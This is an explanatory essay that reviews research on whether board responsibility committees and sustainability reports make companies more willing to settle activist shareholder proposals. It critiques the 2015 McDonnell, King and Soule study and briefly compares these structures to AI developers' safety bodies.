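# Do corporate responsibility structures make firms more receptive to activist demands?

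## What are responsibility structures, and what does it mean for a firm to be receptive?

Responsibility structures are the standing committees, reports, officers, teams and written policies a company uses to manage its social or safety obligations. Examples include a board committee that reviews working conditions at suppliers, a yearly sustainability report and a director of compliance. Companies have often set them up while under attack. In 1970 activists put two proposals to General Motors shareholders, one to enlarge the company's board and one to create a committee that would report on matters such as air pollution and vehicle safety. Each got less than 3 per cent of the vote. Within months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), GM had named its first African-American director and created board committees to supervise its environmental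 and social efforts.

In *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, McDonnell, King and Soule (2015) measured two responsibility structures, the responsibility report and the board responsibility committee. They call these "social management devices" because firms adopt them to manage their social image. They followed 300 large US firms from 1993 to 2009 and found that firms that adopted the structures became more receptive to activists than similar firms that had not. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in the two groups.

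### Private politics and the openness of a firm

Activists who want a company to behave differently can ask a government for a law or go directly to the company, which is called private politics. In *Private Politics*, Baron (2003) explained that it is "private" because the parties do not rely on lawmaking or the courts, and "politics" because people are trying to further their interests by imposing their will on others. In a magazine article, Baron (2003) gave the example of Greenpeace Australia, which objected to the HFCs (coolants that are also greenhouse gases) in Coca-Cola's drinks machines. Instead of lobbying the Australian government or the US Congress to ban them, Greenpeace made a poster of Coke's polar bears on a melting ice cap, captioned "Enjoy Climate Change", and urged the public to paste it on Coke machines.

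Some companies give in to activist demands quickly and others never do. To explain the difference, researchers borrowed an idea from the study of movements that target states. A movement's chances against a government depend partly on the movement's numbers and skill, but also on how many points of access the government's institutions offer and whether anyone in office is sympathetic. Scholars call these conditions the political opportunity structure. The conditions can change. For example, McDonnell and colleagues recall that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 included women among the groups it protected from job discrimination, which created an opening, largely by accident, for the women's movement that followed.

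The corporate opportunity structure is the set of features of a firm that make activism against it easier or harder to start and to win. The concept applies to firms an idea previously applied to states. Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick (2014), in *CEO Ideology as an Element of the Corporate Opportunity Structure*, argued that a chief executive's politics are one such feature, because employees read them as a signal when considering whether to agitate. Other researchers have pointed to size, status and reputation. The state still matters, because regulators decide how far a company may shut its critics out.

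Meyer and Minkoff (2004) repeat an earlier warning that the concept of political opportunity risks becoming "a sponge that soaks up every aspect" of a movement's surroundings. The corporate version would likewise explain nothing if anything that helped a campaign win counted as opportunity after the fact. McDonnell and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at one kind of behaviour, a firm's responses to shareholder proposals. They argue that activists change a firm's openness through its responsibility structures, whereas most earlier work treated a target's openness as fixed.

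### What the structures do in a year

A board responsibility committee is a small group of directors who meet several times a year to review the company's conduct on matters such as labour and the environment and make recommendations. General Electric said the committee it introduced in 2003 would oversee the company's positions on social responsibility and on public issues that affect investors and others. Members have a personal reason to pay attention because people can blame them for a scandal that breaks while they serve.

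How common these committees are depends on where one looks. In a summary for the Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability, McDonnell put the share at roughly a third of Fortune 500 companies. Chu, Li and Zou (2024), in *Corporate Social Responsibility Committee*, looked at listed companies worldwide and found a far lower figure, which rose only from 8.5 per cent in 2002 to 10.6 per cent in 2018. (They left out India and South Africa, where the law requires some form of committee.)

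The annual responsibility report takes up more people's time. Staff have to collect figures from across the company on subjects such as emissions, injuries and supplier audits, and someone senior has to approve the report. This work alone draws attention to these subjects inside the firm. Once the report is public, an activist can compare the company's conduct with its stated priorities.

Between committee meetings, a designated officer drafts the report, briefs directors and answers campaigners' letters. A stakeholder panel is a looser arrangement in which the company invites outsiders, perhaps from charities, unions and universities, to comment on its plans or its draft report once or a few times a year. The company normally picks the members and can ignore their comments.

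These structures also matter to insider activists, the employees, managers or directors who press for a movement's aims from within the firm. McDonnell and colleagues cite research showing that employee groups helped win benefits for same-sex partners at American companies. A committee or an officer gives these activists somewhere to take a complaint.

There are two standard reasons to doubt that responsibility structures help activists. One is decoupling, in which a firm adopts a formal structure or policy but leaves the underlying work unchanged. The other is co-optation, in which an organisation draws critics into its processes so that their opposition weakens. The sociologist Philip Selznick, who described co-optation in 1949, thought it might change the organisation too. McDonnell and colleagues build on that idea, suggesting that activists gradually co-opt the firm. They allow that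 the activists may also grow milder in the process, but they did not test this.

### Nike

McDonnell and colleagues use Nike as their example. From the 1970s to the 1990s, activists accused the company of relying on sweatshop labour, and Nike resisted. Its director of compliance, Todd McKean, later described its early attitude as "we don't own the factories." In the late 1990s, protests spread to more than 40 universities with Nike contracts. According to the study, Nike adopted a code of conduct for its factories in 1999 and audited them more than 600 times over the next five years. In 2001, it began sending shareholders an annual responsibility report and set up a Corporate Responsibility Committee of four independent directors, with a charter covering labour, diversity and the environment.

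McDonnell and colleagues report that by 2015 Nike had conceded to all but two of the social proposals its shareholders had submitted in twenty years. It had also worked with Greenpeace.

The paper presents this story as anecdotal. Activists kept up their pressure until Nike changed course, so it is plausible that the pressure caused the change. But those twenty years began around 1995, well before the committee or the report existed. Some of Nike's willingness to settle may therefore predate the structures that are supposed to explain it, and which came first cannot be established from one company's history.

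### How a shareholder proposal works

The main evidence on receptivity comes from shareholder proposals, which are resolutions that a shareholder puts to a vote at the annual meeting. Anyone with a modest holding can file one, and campaign groups buy shares to do so. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, for example, reported in 2010 that it held stock in over 80 companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, sets out the procedure in its rule *Shareholder proposals*.

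1. The shareholder writes a proposal of no more than 500 words, supporting statement included. It must reach the company at least 120 days before the anniversary of last year's proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders what they will vote on. During the years of the 2015 study, $2,000 of stock held for one year was enough to qualify. The tighter rule adopted in 2020 asks for three years at that sum, two years at $15,000 or one year at $25,000.
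2. The company checks eligibility and form. It has 14 days to point out a defect, and the shareholder then has 14 days to fix it.
3. The two sides may negotiate. If the company agrees to do enough of what the shareholder wants, the shareholder withdraws the proposal and there is no vote.
4. A company that wants to leave the proposal out must send the SEC its reasons at least 80 days before it files the final proxy statement. The rule lists 13 grounds, among them that the matter belongs to "ordinary business operations" or that the company has already substantially done what the proposal asks. For decades companies also asked SEC staff for a "no-action letter", a statement that the staff would not recommend enforcement if the proposal were missing. These letters bound nobody, but most companies and shareholders treated them as final.
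5. Whatever remains goes to a vote. Nearly all proposals are requests, so even a majority does not oblige the board to act. Majorities were rare in any case: McDonnell and colleagues cite a count of 1,181 proposals at the 250 largest companies between 2006 and 2014, of which four won one.

A firm can therefore settle, allow a vote or try to exclude the proposal, and firms facing similar demands have done all three. Until 2009 the SEC let companies exclude proposals about assessing environmental risk. Mead Corporation and Willamette Industries excluded such proposals in 2001. General Electric, Eastman Kodak and Tyco allowed votes on theirs, although they could have fought them. Gillette conceded in 2003, and the proponents withdrew their proposal. Because Gillette could legally have refused, its settlement is better evidence of its receptiveness than one made under a legal duty would be.

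SEC staff stopped answering any exclusion requests under this procedure on 14 August 2026, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026), though companies must still give notice when they leave a proposal out. A month later the Commission proposed abolishing the rule, arguing in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that it exceeds the agency's legal authority. If the rule is abolished, shareholders would generally have to send out their own materials to win votes, unless state law or the company's charter or bylaws gave them a right to use the company's, as Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* explains. Filings have already fallen, with social proposals down from 209 in the 2025 season to 141 in 2026 and environmental ones down from 110 to 75, according to the law firm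 A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026).

Researchers therefore can't compare a company's record in 2026 with its record in 2005, because companies no longer have to argue their case before a regulator to exclude a proposal. They can leave it out and accept the risk of a lawsuit.

### Scoring receptivity

Receptivity is how favourably a firm responds to activist demands. McDonnell and colleagues scored it between -1 and 1, using a formula other researchers had applied to favourable and unfavourable press coverage. For each firm and year, they counted the social proposals withdrawn after a settlement (P), those the firm tried to exclude (N) and the total received (V). If P is larger than N, the score is (P² − PN)/V². If N is larger, it is (PN − N²)/V², and if they are equal, it is zero.

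A firm that receives five proposals, settles three, lets one go to a vote and challenges one scores (9 − 3)/25, or 0.24. It would score 1 if it settled all five, 0 if it let all five go to a vote, and −1 if it challenged all five. The score is not proportional to the share of proposals settled, so a firm that settles half and allows votes on the rest gets 0.25, not 0.5. In a year without proposals, a firm keeps its last score, on the theory that activists rely on its reputation.

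P is the weak point of the score. The Congressional Research Service notes that a withdrawal "often" (so not always) signals a settlement, and that the terms of many settlements, or even their existence, stay private. The SEC does not oversee settlements, and nobody keeps a central register of them. The score can therefore record that a firm appeared to agree to something, but not what it agreed to or whether it followed through.

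### Access, concession, implementation, result

Arguments about whether activism "works" on companies tend to conflate four things. Access means getting a hearing, such as a place on the ballot, a meeting with an officer, or a seat on a panel. A concession is the firm's agreement to all or part of a demand, whether or not the firm follows through. Implementation means doing what the firm agreed to do. The real-world result is a change in the problem the activists were worried about, such as injuries in a factory.

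Nike's committee offered a form of access, its settled proposals were concessions, and its six hundred audits were part of implementing the code. The number of audits doesn't show whether the people sewing the shoes were better off. Setting up a committee or issuing a report is a concession only if someone had demanded it. Miller (2014) makes this point about the 2015 research in *Sarah Soule*, saying that neither is a clear "yes" to activists, though both leave a firm more exposed to the next campaign.

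The receptivity score covers only access and concession, not results. Chu and colleagues studied results using data on more than 18,000 listed firms in 71 countries. They found that companies which chose to create a responsibility committee later had lower carbon emissions and fewer employee injuries. In India and South Africa, where committees are compulsory, they found no significant link. They take this as a sign that committees work when firms adopt them after weighing costs and benefits. Another possible explanation is that the firms that volunteer are the ones already planning to improve. The study also doesn't show whether activists got what they asked for, because it examines committees rather than demands.

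### The nearest equivalents at AI developers

AI developers have their own responsibility structures, which focus more on safety than on social image. Shareholder proposals are an option at only some developers, because the federal rule covers companies that are listed on an exchange or exceed certain thresholds of assets and shareholders. At the others, outsiders depend on open letters, staff petitions and the press, and no public file records how the company answered. The structures correspond roughly as follows.

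- A board responsibility committee resembles a board safety committee, or a separate oversight body. The match is loose when the body sits outside the board, since it may have the power to appoint directors or no power beyond giving advice.
- An annual responsibility report resembles the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. The annual report covers a whole company on a regular date, though, while a model report covers one product and comes out when the company chooses to release it.
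- A code of conduct like Nike's resembles a safety framework, the published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply. Nike's code governed factories that other firms owned. A safety framework governs the company that wrote it.
- A designated officer resembles a head of safety or a responsible-AI executive, together with their team. This is a poor fit in one respect: safety staff often test and help to build the product, which a compliance officer at a shoe company does not.
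- A stakeholder panel resembles the outside experts who advise a developer or test its models before release. Testers look for faults in a model, however, and do not usually speak for a group that has demands to make.

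## Do firms that adopt these structures concede more afterwards?

Firms that start publishing a responsibility report or set up a board responsibility committee become more willing to settle with activists than similar firms that do neither. However, the adopters' willingness rises only slightly, and most of the gap is due to a decline among the similar firms. Both findings come from McDonnell and colleagues, and nobody appears to have repeated their comparison since.

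They argue that activism pushes firms to adopt these structures, which then make the firms more receptive. Each step needed its own test, because a company targeted by activists could easily set up a committee and keep refusing every demand.

### The two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that firms facing more activist challenges are more likely to adopt a responsibility structure. A company can often get through one boycott with a few press statements. If the campaigns continue, its reputation suffers and investors start to see it as risky, so its managers look for a more permanent response.

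The second hypothesis is that firms become more receptive after adopting these structures, even if they did so only to protect their image. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that reports could have this effect by giving activists information to use against the company, and committees by making particular directors accountable for its conduct. Many of those directors also come from charities and campaign groups.

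We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, because it has no data on what the committees discussed or how activists used the reports. If accountability mattered much more than information, committees should have had a clearly larger effect than reports, but the two effects were about the same size.

### Three hundred firms over seventeen years

McDonnell and colleagues randomly selected 300 firms that existed before 1990 and had been in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, at some point between 1993 and 2009. They recorded two kinds of challenge to these firms, one of which was boycotts. Research assistants searched a news database for each company's name and found 439 articles about 210 boycotts, just over a fifth of which ended in a concession.

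The data on shareholder proposals came from the archive of the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, which began as a coalition of religious organisations and has coordinated shareholder activism since 1971. The archive lists who filed each proposal on a social issue, what it asked for and how the company responded. The average firm in the sample faced about one such proposal every two years and one boycott every sixteen years.

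The researchers read the paragraph about each board committee in companies' proxy statements and counted the committee if the paragraph mentioned social responsibility, social policy, public policy or the environment. This definition is broad, since a public policy committee might spend most of its time on lobbying. For reports, they used the archive of the Global Reporting Initiative, which publishes a reporting standard, so a firm whose report wasn't in the archive would count as having none. In an average year, about 20 per cent of the firms had a committee and 7 per cent had a report.

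The research did not cover officers, staff teams or written policies, so the results can't show that appointing a head of sustainability makes a company more receptive to activist demands.

They also measured receptivity only through responses to shareholder proposals. Boycotts count as attacks in the study, but giving in to one did not raise a firm's receptivity score. They used proposals because a company has to fight one through a formal public process, so outsiders can tell a hostile company from one that merely lets the vote go ahead. With a boycott, outsiders can usually see only whether the company gave in. The study therefore leaves open whether adopters also yield more often to boycotts.

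### Do attacks lead firms to adopt?

To test the first hypothesis, McDonnell and colleagues took the firms that did not yet have a report (or a committee) in a given year and estimated how the chance of adopting one depended on the number of challenges the year before. They adjusted for size, press coverage, financial performance, standing among peers, social responsibility ratings, past receptivity, industry and the general trend over time.

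Each extra challenge raised the odds of starting a report by about 16 per cent (a coefficient of 0.151 on a log scale) and the odds of forming a committee by about 26 per cent (0.235). The effects multiply, so a firm with five more challenges than another would have roughly twice the odds of starting a report and three times the odds of forming a committee.

These increases are from a small base. In a typical year, about 1.6 per cent of firms without a report started one, and about 1.1 per cent of those without a committee formed one. One more challenge would raise the first figure to about 1.9 per cent and the second to just under 1.4 per cent. Most firms that activists challenged in a given year adopted neither.

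The result for reports is also less certain than the paper suggests. The coefficient is 0.151 with a standard error of 0.080, so it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in a two-sided test. The paper marks it as significant, but it is significant only under a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that activism can't make reports less likely. The result for committees is significant under the two-sided test.

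The kind of attack seemed to matter too. When the researchers counted proposals and boycotts separately, proposals predicted reports, with each additional proposal raising the odds by about 21 per cent, and boycotts predicted committees, with each additional boycott raising the odds by about 65 per cent. They had not predicted this, but they offer an explanation. Proposals make investors and analysts think a company is risky, and a report gives them more information. Boycotts draw bad press that damages a company's reputation, and a committee lets the company talk to its critics before a complaint becomes a campaign.

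This pattern is suggestive at best, because in a model that estimated both kinds of adoption together, proposals also predicted committees, and did so more reliably than boycotts. The safer conclusion is that pressure in general makes adoption more likely, not that each tactic produces its own structure.

Firms with a committee had roughly twice the odds of starting a report, and firms with a report had nearly five times the odds of forming a committee. A firm's past receptivity did not predict adoption. Firms that already settled with activists were no more likely to set up a committee than firms that fought them.

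McDonnell and colleagues read the proposals to check whether firms had adopted these structures because activists asked for them, which would make adoption a concession rather than a defence. None of the proposals asked for a committee. They found 194 that asked for a report or for more detail in one, but only three companies issued their first report in the year after such a request. Leaving out those three companies did not change the results.

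### Do adopters then become more receptive?

The second test matters more for activists, and it required a comparison group. McDonnell and colleagues used the results of the first test to estimate how likely each firm was to adopt in each year. They then paired every adopter with the firm that did not adopt but had the closest estimated chance of doing so that year. This gave 121 pairs, 77 for reports and 44 for committees.

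From the year before adoption to the year after, adopters' receptivity scores rose by 0.232 relative to those of their matched firms. The estimate was 0.232 for reports alone and 0.261 for committees alone. That difference is far too small, given the margins of error, to say that committees work better.

The researchers also repeated the comparison over longer periods, to rule out the possibility that companies are more receptive to activists only while launching their first report. Four years after adoption the gap was still 0.212, although that estimate rested on only 73 pairs.

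### What a rise of 0.232 means in settled proposals

For a company that never tries to exclude a proposal, the receptivity score is the square of the share of proposals it settles. With five proposals, settling two gives a score of 0.16 and settling three gives 0.36. So for a company that already settles some proposals, a rise of 0.232 means settling about one more in every five. A company that had been letting every proposal go to a vote would have to start settling almost half of them to achieve the same rise, because the first few settlements add little to the score.

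Few firms received five proposals in a year, though. A firm with a single proposal can only score 1 if it settles, 0 if it allows a vote and -1 if it tries to exclude the proposal. If all 121 adopters had been in that position, an average gain of 0.232 would mean that about 28 of them settled a proposal that they would otherwise have put to a vote. That would be a meaningful improvement for activists, but it would depend on the decisions of a few dozen companies. The score also carries over from year to year when a firm receives no proposals, so some firms' scores could not have changed at all between the two readings. (The researchers got similar results when they left out the years without proposals.)

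The score also doesn't record whether companies keep the promises they make in settlements. Ceres, a US group that works with investors on environmental issues, examined 66 climate commitments that companies made in exchange for the withdrawal of resolutions filed in 2021. Companies had fully or mostly carried out more than two-thirds of them, according to the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment. If that is typical, most settlements do more than spare companies an embarrassing vote. However, the figure covers only climate commitments from one year's resolutions, and it doesn't show whether companies with a committee keep their promises more often than companies without one.

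McDonnell and colleagues also ran their comparison using a rating agency's social responsibility scores instead of receptivity. The adopters' scores did not improve relative to those of their matches. The researchers included this test to show that the adopters had not become more open because they were becoming better companies overall. But the result also means that the adopters settled more often without any visible improvement in their overall conduct, at least by the agency's ratings. The agency had no ratings for 1,378 of the roughly 5,100 yearly observations, so the researchers used statistical estimates for those.

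### Most of the gap comes from the firms that did not adopt

The difference of 0.232 could arise because the adopters became more receptive, their matches became less receptive, or both. The paper also reports the change among the matches, and adding that to the difference gives the change among the adopters.

| Period, starting the year before adoption | Change in matched firms | Difference | Change in adopters | Pairs |
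|---|---|---|---|---|
| To one year after | -0.147 | 0.232 | 0.085 | 121 |
| To two years after | -0.113 | 0.154 | 0.041 | 100 |
| To three years after | -0.108 | 0.228 | 0.120 | 85 |
| To four years after | -0.136 | 0.212 | 0.076 | 73 |

In the main comparison, the adopters rose by 0.085 and the matched firms, which did not adopt, fell by 0.147, so nearly two-thirds of the gap comes from the matched firms' decline. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the adopters' rise is too small to distinguish from no change. Firms that started a report rose by about 0.07 and firms that formed a committee by about 0.14, although the committee figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 44 pairs.

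This doesn't make the finding wrong. The method compares adopters with similar firms because a general trend can hide an effect. If companies everywhere were getting tougher on activists, an adopter that stayed the same would be conceding more than expected. McDonnell and colleagues mention a 2008 analysis that found companies were excluding more proposals, which is some sign of such a trend. Settlement rates have dropped more recently too. Ballotpedia's *Shareholder proposal withdrawals drop to 10-year low (2024)* reported that fewer proposals were withdrawn before a vote in the 2024 season than in any of the previous ten years.

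Companies under attack seem to tend to become less willing to concede, and a committee or a report seems to keep some of them from doing so. This explanation fits the numbers better than the paper's description of adopters as opening up to activists. An activist who had dealt with one adopter for several years might not notice any change. Even this limited effect can be attributed to the structures only if the paired firms were sufficiently alike.

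### A committee is not a sign of a receptive firm

Across all firms and years in the study, receptivity had practically no correlation with having a committee (0.01) or a report (-0.03). The data therefore don't support the idea that activists should look for companies with committees and reports because they are more likely to settle.

The observed correlation is lower than an effect of about 0.2 on the score should produce. If the structures had the same effect everywhere and the firms were otherwise alike, the correlation should be roughly 0.17 for committees and 0.11 for reports, so something must be offsetting the effect.

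The likely reason is that firms with these structures already differed from the others. Activists challenged them more often, and heavily challenged firms were often hostile. Firms with negative receptivity scores received an average of 1.46 proposals a year, compared with 0.63 for firms with positive scores and 0.30 for those with scores of zero. If challenges push firms to form committees, many firms with committees will have a history of fighting activists hard. A committee might make such a firm less hostile than it would have been but still no more receptive than the average firm.

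The 2015 finding describes how firms changed after adoption, relative to matched firms. It doesn't show how a particular company with a committee will respond. A company's record of past settlements would be a more direct guide.

### Later evidence that activism produces disclosure

Later researchers have mostly studied the first step of the argument, that activism leads firms to adopt these structures. But activists choose their targets, and they may go after companies that are already about to change, perhaps because a sympathetic manager has told them so. The activism would then look more effective than it was. McDonnell and colleagues tried to deal with this by predicting each firm's challenges from its earlier boycotts and proposals and from concerns about its human rights record. This helps only a little, because whatever attracted activists to a company one year probably attracted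 them the year before.

Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2021) used a better approach in *Shareholder activism and firms' voluntary disclosure of climate change risks*. They studied 265 large US companies between 2010 and 2016, using answers to a yearly climate change questionnaire from CDP, a non-profit. Companies could disclose three kinds of risk: regulatory, physical (such as floods), and other (such as damage to reputation). The average company disclosed 2.2 of the three.

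For each environmental proposal a company received, the number of kinds of risk it disclosed rose by 0.101 the next year, or about 4.6 per cent. At that rate, it took about ten proposals to get one more kind disclosed. The effect may look small partly because many companies already disclosed all three kinds and could not add more.

Because investors choose which companies to target, Flammer and colleagues looked at "waves", in which one investor sends the same proposal to at least five companies in a season. An investor who does this is probably following a general agenda, not reacting to something it knows about one company. When they counted only activism from waves, the estimate rose to 0.350, or about one more kind of risk disclosed for every three proposals. This is good evidence that the activism caused the disclosure, though it isn't perfect, because the investor still picked those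 companies from everything it owns.

They also report that proposals from institutional investors, such as pension funds, had more effect than those from individuals, unions and religious groups, and that long-term investors had more effect than short-term ones. I would not put much weight on these comparisons, because the differences between the groups could easily have arisen by chance.

Companies disclosed more even though most of these proposals would have lost their votes. Earlier research put average support for social and environmental proposals at 13.5 per cent. Investors seem to have welcomed the disclosures. Across 248 disclosures that followed activism, share prices rose by about 1 per cent more than expected over the 21 trading days around the disclosure. Managers who fear that openness will hurt the share price may therefore be overestimating the risk.

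This study strengthens the 2015 argument's claim that activism leads to disclosure. But activists in these campaigns often asked for climate disclosure, so a company that provided it may simply have been conceding. Flammer and colleagues did not examine whether the companies that disclosed more later settled more proposals on other subjects, as they should if the second step of the argument is correct.

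### Scattered demands may produce less real change

The 2015 study counts challenges regardless of subject, so six proposals on factory safety count the same as six proposals on six different subjects. Bams, van der Kroft and Maas (2026) argue in a working paper, *Heterogeneous stakeholder pressure*, that this difference matters a great deal. A company has limited money and attention, and if it has to respond to everything at once, it may do a little about each problem and solve none.

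The researchers measured how varied the demands on a company were by the range of subjects in its shareholder proposals and the range of groups that filed them. They then sorted companies by their approach to social responsibility, separating what a company says it does from what happens. On workplace safety, for example, policies, reports and training programmes count as symbolic, while accident and injury rates count as substantive. Companies in the substantive group had good results without an especially large number of policies.

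An increase of one standard deviation in how scattered demands were, a fairly ordinary difference between companies, lowered the share of firms taking a substantive approach by 7 to 8 percentage points. This held whether the subjects of the demands or the groups filing them were scattered. Like Flammer and colleagues, the researchers used waves of proposals to check that activists were not just picking worse companies. Scattered pressure was also associated with higher emissions, more accidents and less satisfied employees, although the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

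Together with the 2015 results, this suggests that a company facing many unrelated campaigns may be more likely to publish a responsibility report and less likely to fix the problems described in it. Neither study tests this directly, but Bams and colleagues found that US manufacturers with high symbolic scores tended to release more toxic pollution, as one would expect if some companies use policies and reports as a substitute for action.

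Having many different groups involved did less damage when those groups filed proposals together, presumably because they had to agree on what they wanted first. It also did less damage at companies whose managers were more receptive. Bams and colleagues cite the 2015 study here, but they use "receptive" to mean that managers are generally open to social responsibility, not that a company has a record of settling proposals. Their result therefore doesn't show that a committee or a report would help.

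### Nobody has repeated the main comparison

The evidence that firms become more receptive after adopting these structures still comes from the original 121 pairs. The research index IDEAS lists about sixty works up to 2025 that cite McDonnell and colleagues, and none has a title suggesting that it repeats the comparison. The apparent lack of a replication is a weakness because the original finding has wide margins of error.

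The study is also worth repeating because companies may now adopt these structures for different reasons. Between 1993 and 2009 few companies had them, and a company that adopted one was often responding to attacks. McDonnell and colleagues expected that as the structures became common, some firms would adopt them to copy their peers or to prevent trouble. A committee that a company sets up because its competitors have one may have less influence than one it sets up during a boycott.

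Researchers could do this with data from 2010 to 2024. More recent seasons would be harder to use because the SEC's procedure has changed and there are fewer cases. SquareWell Partners' *What Do Shareholders Propose* (2026) reports that US environmental and social proposals fell by 157 between 2024 and the first half of 2025. When a company receives no proposals, researchers have nothing new to score.

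## Is the structure the cause, or were these firms already changing?

Companies choose whether to set up a responsibility committee, and the factors that lead them to do so may also make them more willing to settle with activists. McDonnell and colleagues paired each adopter with a similar firm, which only partly separates the committee's effect from those other factors. Their result is consistent with committees and reports making firms more receptive, but new managers, new shareholders or an unusual year among the matched firms could also explain it.

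### New managers and new shareholders

Suppose a new chief executive thinks fighting religious investors over factory conditions is a waste of time. In her first year, she sets up a board committee and tells the company's lawyers to settle proposals where they can. Outsiders would see the company make concessions after creating the committee, but the concessions would result from her instructions to the lawyers, not from the committee.

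Matching can't rule out that these firms were already changing, because it works only on traits researchers have measured, and McDonnell and colleagues had no data on who ran or owned each company. They gave each firm its own baseline, which removes permanent differences, such as a long habit of compromise, but not a change that happened at the same time as the committee was created.

Ownership is a serious worry because it could explain both the committees and the receptiveness. In their worldwide study of committees, Chu and colleagues found that a company became more likely to form one as socially conscious institutional investors increased their stake. Those investors could also be pressing managers to settle with activists. A company was also more likely to form a committee when its own profits were falling, and companies in trouble often change their managers, which could affect how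 they respond to activists.

McDonnell and colleagues mainly answer that adopters' social responsibility ratings did not improve relative to their matched firms' ratings. This is reasonable evidence against the idea that adopters were becoming more responsible in general, but it does little to rule out cases like the chief executive in the example, who simply prefers settling to fighting and may have no plans to change the factories.

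They also report that the two groups' receptivity did not differ significantly in the year before adoption, but this is weak evidence that the groups were alike. The estimated difference was 0.438 with a standard error of 0.491, so the true difference could be anything from about -0.5 to 1.4, on a score that runs only from -1 to 1. The estimate is this imprecise because the model gives each firm its own baseline, so the difference is estimated only from firms that appear in both groups, such as a matched firm that later adopts a structure.

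### One reading before adoption

Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the committee, the adopters would have followed the same path as their matches. Researchers usually check this by looking at several years before the change. McDonnell and colleagues used one reading before adoption and one after, so they can't distinguish a firm that had been growing more receptive for five years from one that began when it set up its committee. Their longer comparisons extend only the period after adoption.

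The researchers probably had the data to look further back. The odds that a firm would start reporting rose by about 27 per cent a year over the period, which means many firms started late, when they already had years of scores.

The check matters more because most of the gap comes from the matched firms' decline. That decline may reflect companies in general becoming less receptive, but it could also be regression to the mean, where an unusually high score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. A firm that received one proposal and settled it scores 1, the maximum, so its next score can only be the same or lower. If the matches happened to include several such firms, their average would fall regardless of how other companies behaved.

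The researchers paired firms on their estimated chance of adopting a corporate responsibility structure, and past receptivity had almost no bearing on that estimate. Two firms could therefore match closely even if one had always settled with activists and the other had always fought them. Pairing firms with similar records of settling would have prevented this.

Regression to the mean could explain the gap even though it lasted four years, because every later year is compared with the same starting year. If that year was unusually good for the matched firms, they will look worse in every later year.

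### Easier demands

The receptivity score counts a settlement the same whether the proposal was easy or hard to meet, so a company's score can rise because it receives easier proposals. Once a firm publishes a responsibility report, for example, activists can ask it to add a section on water use, which is much easier than starting a report from nothing.

There is some evidence that activists did this. McDonnell and colleagues say that many of the 194 proposals asking for a report, or for more detail in one, went to companies that already published reports and asked for extra material. But these proposals were only about 8 per cent of the roughly 2,400 in the data, so they can't account for the whole result unless they were heavily concentrated among recent adopters. The study doesn't show how they were distributed.

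The researchers adjusted for the number of challenges a firm faced but not for how much each demand would cost. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because activists may ask more of a company they find approachable, and its score would then understate how much it had changed. One remedy would be to look only at seasons in which an investor sent the same proposal to many companies, as Flammer and colleagues did for climate disclosure, and compare the answers of firms with and without a committee.

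### Scores from earlier years

Firms received an average of 0.47 social proposals a year, so more than half of the yearly observations must have had none. Because some firms received many, the share is probably closer to three-quarters. In years without a proposal, a firm kept its last score, so a score labelled "one year before adoption" may describe how the company treated a proposal several years earlier, under different managers.

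Carrying scores forward makes sense if they are meant to measure reputation, but it is less suited to dating a change in behaviour. McDonnell and colleagues also got similar results when they set the score to zero in those years. They don't give figures for that version or for the one that left those years out, so it is hard to know how many pairs the latter kept or how precise it was.

The dates are also a problem. The paper defines a firm's receptivity in any year by its responses to proposals received the year before. If the main comparison follows that definition, the figure for "one year after" adoption covers responses to proposals received in the year of adoption, and some of those responses may have come before the committee first met. The figure for two years after would then be the first that falls clearly after adoption, and its gap of 0.154 is the smallest of the four.

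### The evidence that pressure leads to adoption

The first half of the argument, that activism pushes firms to adopt these structures, is hard to test because activists may pick companies that are about to change anyway. To address this, McDonnell and colleagues predicted each firm's activist challenges from other variables, called instruments. A good instrument affects how much pressure a firm faces this year, and influences whether the firm adopts a structure only through that pressure.

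Two of the three instruments, earlier boycotts and earlier proposals, are invalid under the study's own theory, in which firms set up committees because attacks accumulate. The third, concerns about a firm's human rights record, could lead a board to form a committee without any activist involvement. A statistical test showed no sign of bias in the original count (p = 0.55), but the test is informative only if the instruments are valid.

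The link between total challenges and reports passes a one-sided test but not a two-sided one, which requires an estimate to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The same is true of two other results that the paper marks as significant, both from the model that estimated the two kinds of adoption together. The estimate for proposals and reports is 1.94 standard errors from zero, and the estimate for boycotts and committees is 1.68.

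The manuscript doesn't state whether its tests are one-sided or two-sided, but the pattern of stars suggests one-sided tests for the variables in the hypotheses and two-sided tests for the others. For example, the firm's social responsibility rating is 1.85 standard errors from zero in the same model and has no star. One-sided tests are defensible when a theory predicts a direction, but the manuscript should disclose them.

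The receptivity results all pass the two-sided test, though the estimate for committees alone and the four-year estimate only just do (test statistics of 1.99 and 1.98). The main estimate of 0.232 is more secure, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.08 to 0.38, so the real effect could be about a third of the published figure even if every other assumption holds.

### How much does the whole chain explain?

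McDonnell and colleagues argue that activism leads companies to adopt structures that make them more open to later activism. They tested these two steps separately. They did not estimate how much of activism's effect on later openness comes through committees and reports, or test whether a committee formed under activist pressure works better than one formed for other reasons.

In their data, one extra challenge raised a typical firm's chance of adopting either structure that year by a little over half a percentage point in total. If adoption adds 0.232 to the receptivity score, then one extra challenge adds roughly 0.001 to the average firm's score. One extra challenge a year for ten years would add about 0.01.

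This assumes that firms pushed into adoption respond like the average adopter. They may respond more strongly, but the effect would have to be many times larger to explain much of the difference between open and closed companies. The chain may well describe what happened at Nike, but it can't be the main reason some large firms settle and others fight.

Pressure could also change receptivity directly, without any committee. The study found little evidence of this, since the number of challenges a firm faced had almost no relationship with its score in the main comparison (0.006, standard error 0.031).

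### Do companies behave better afterwards?

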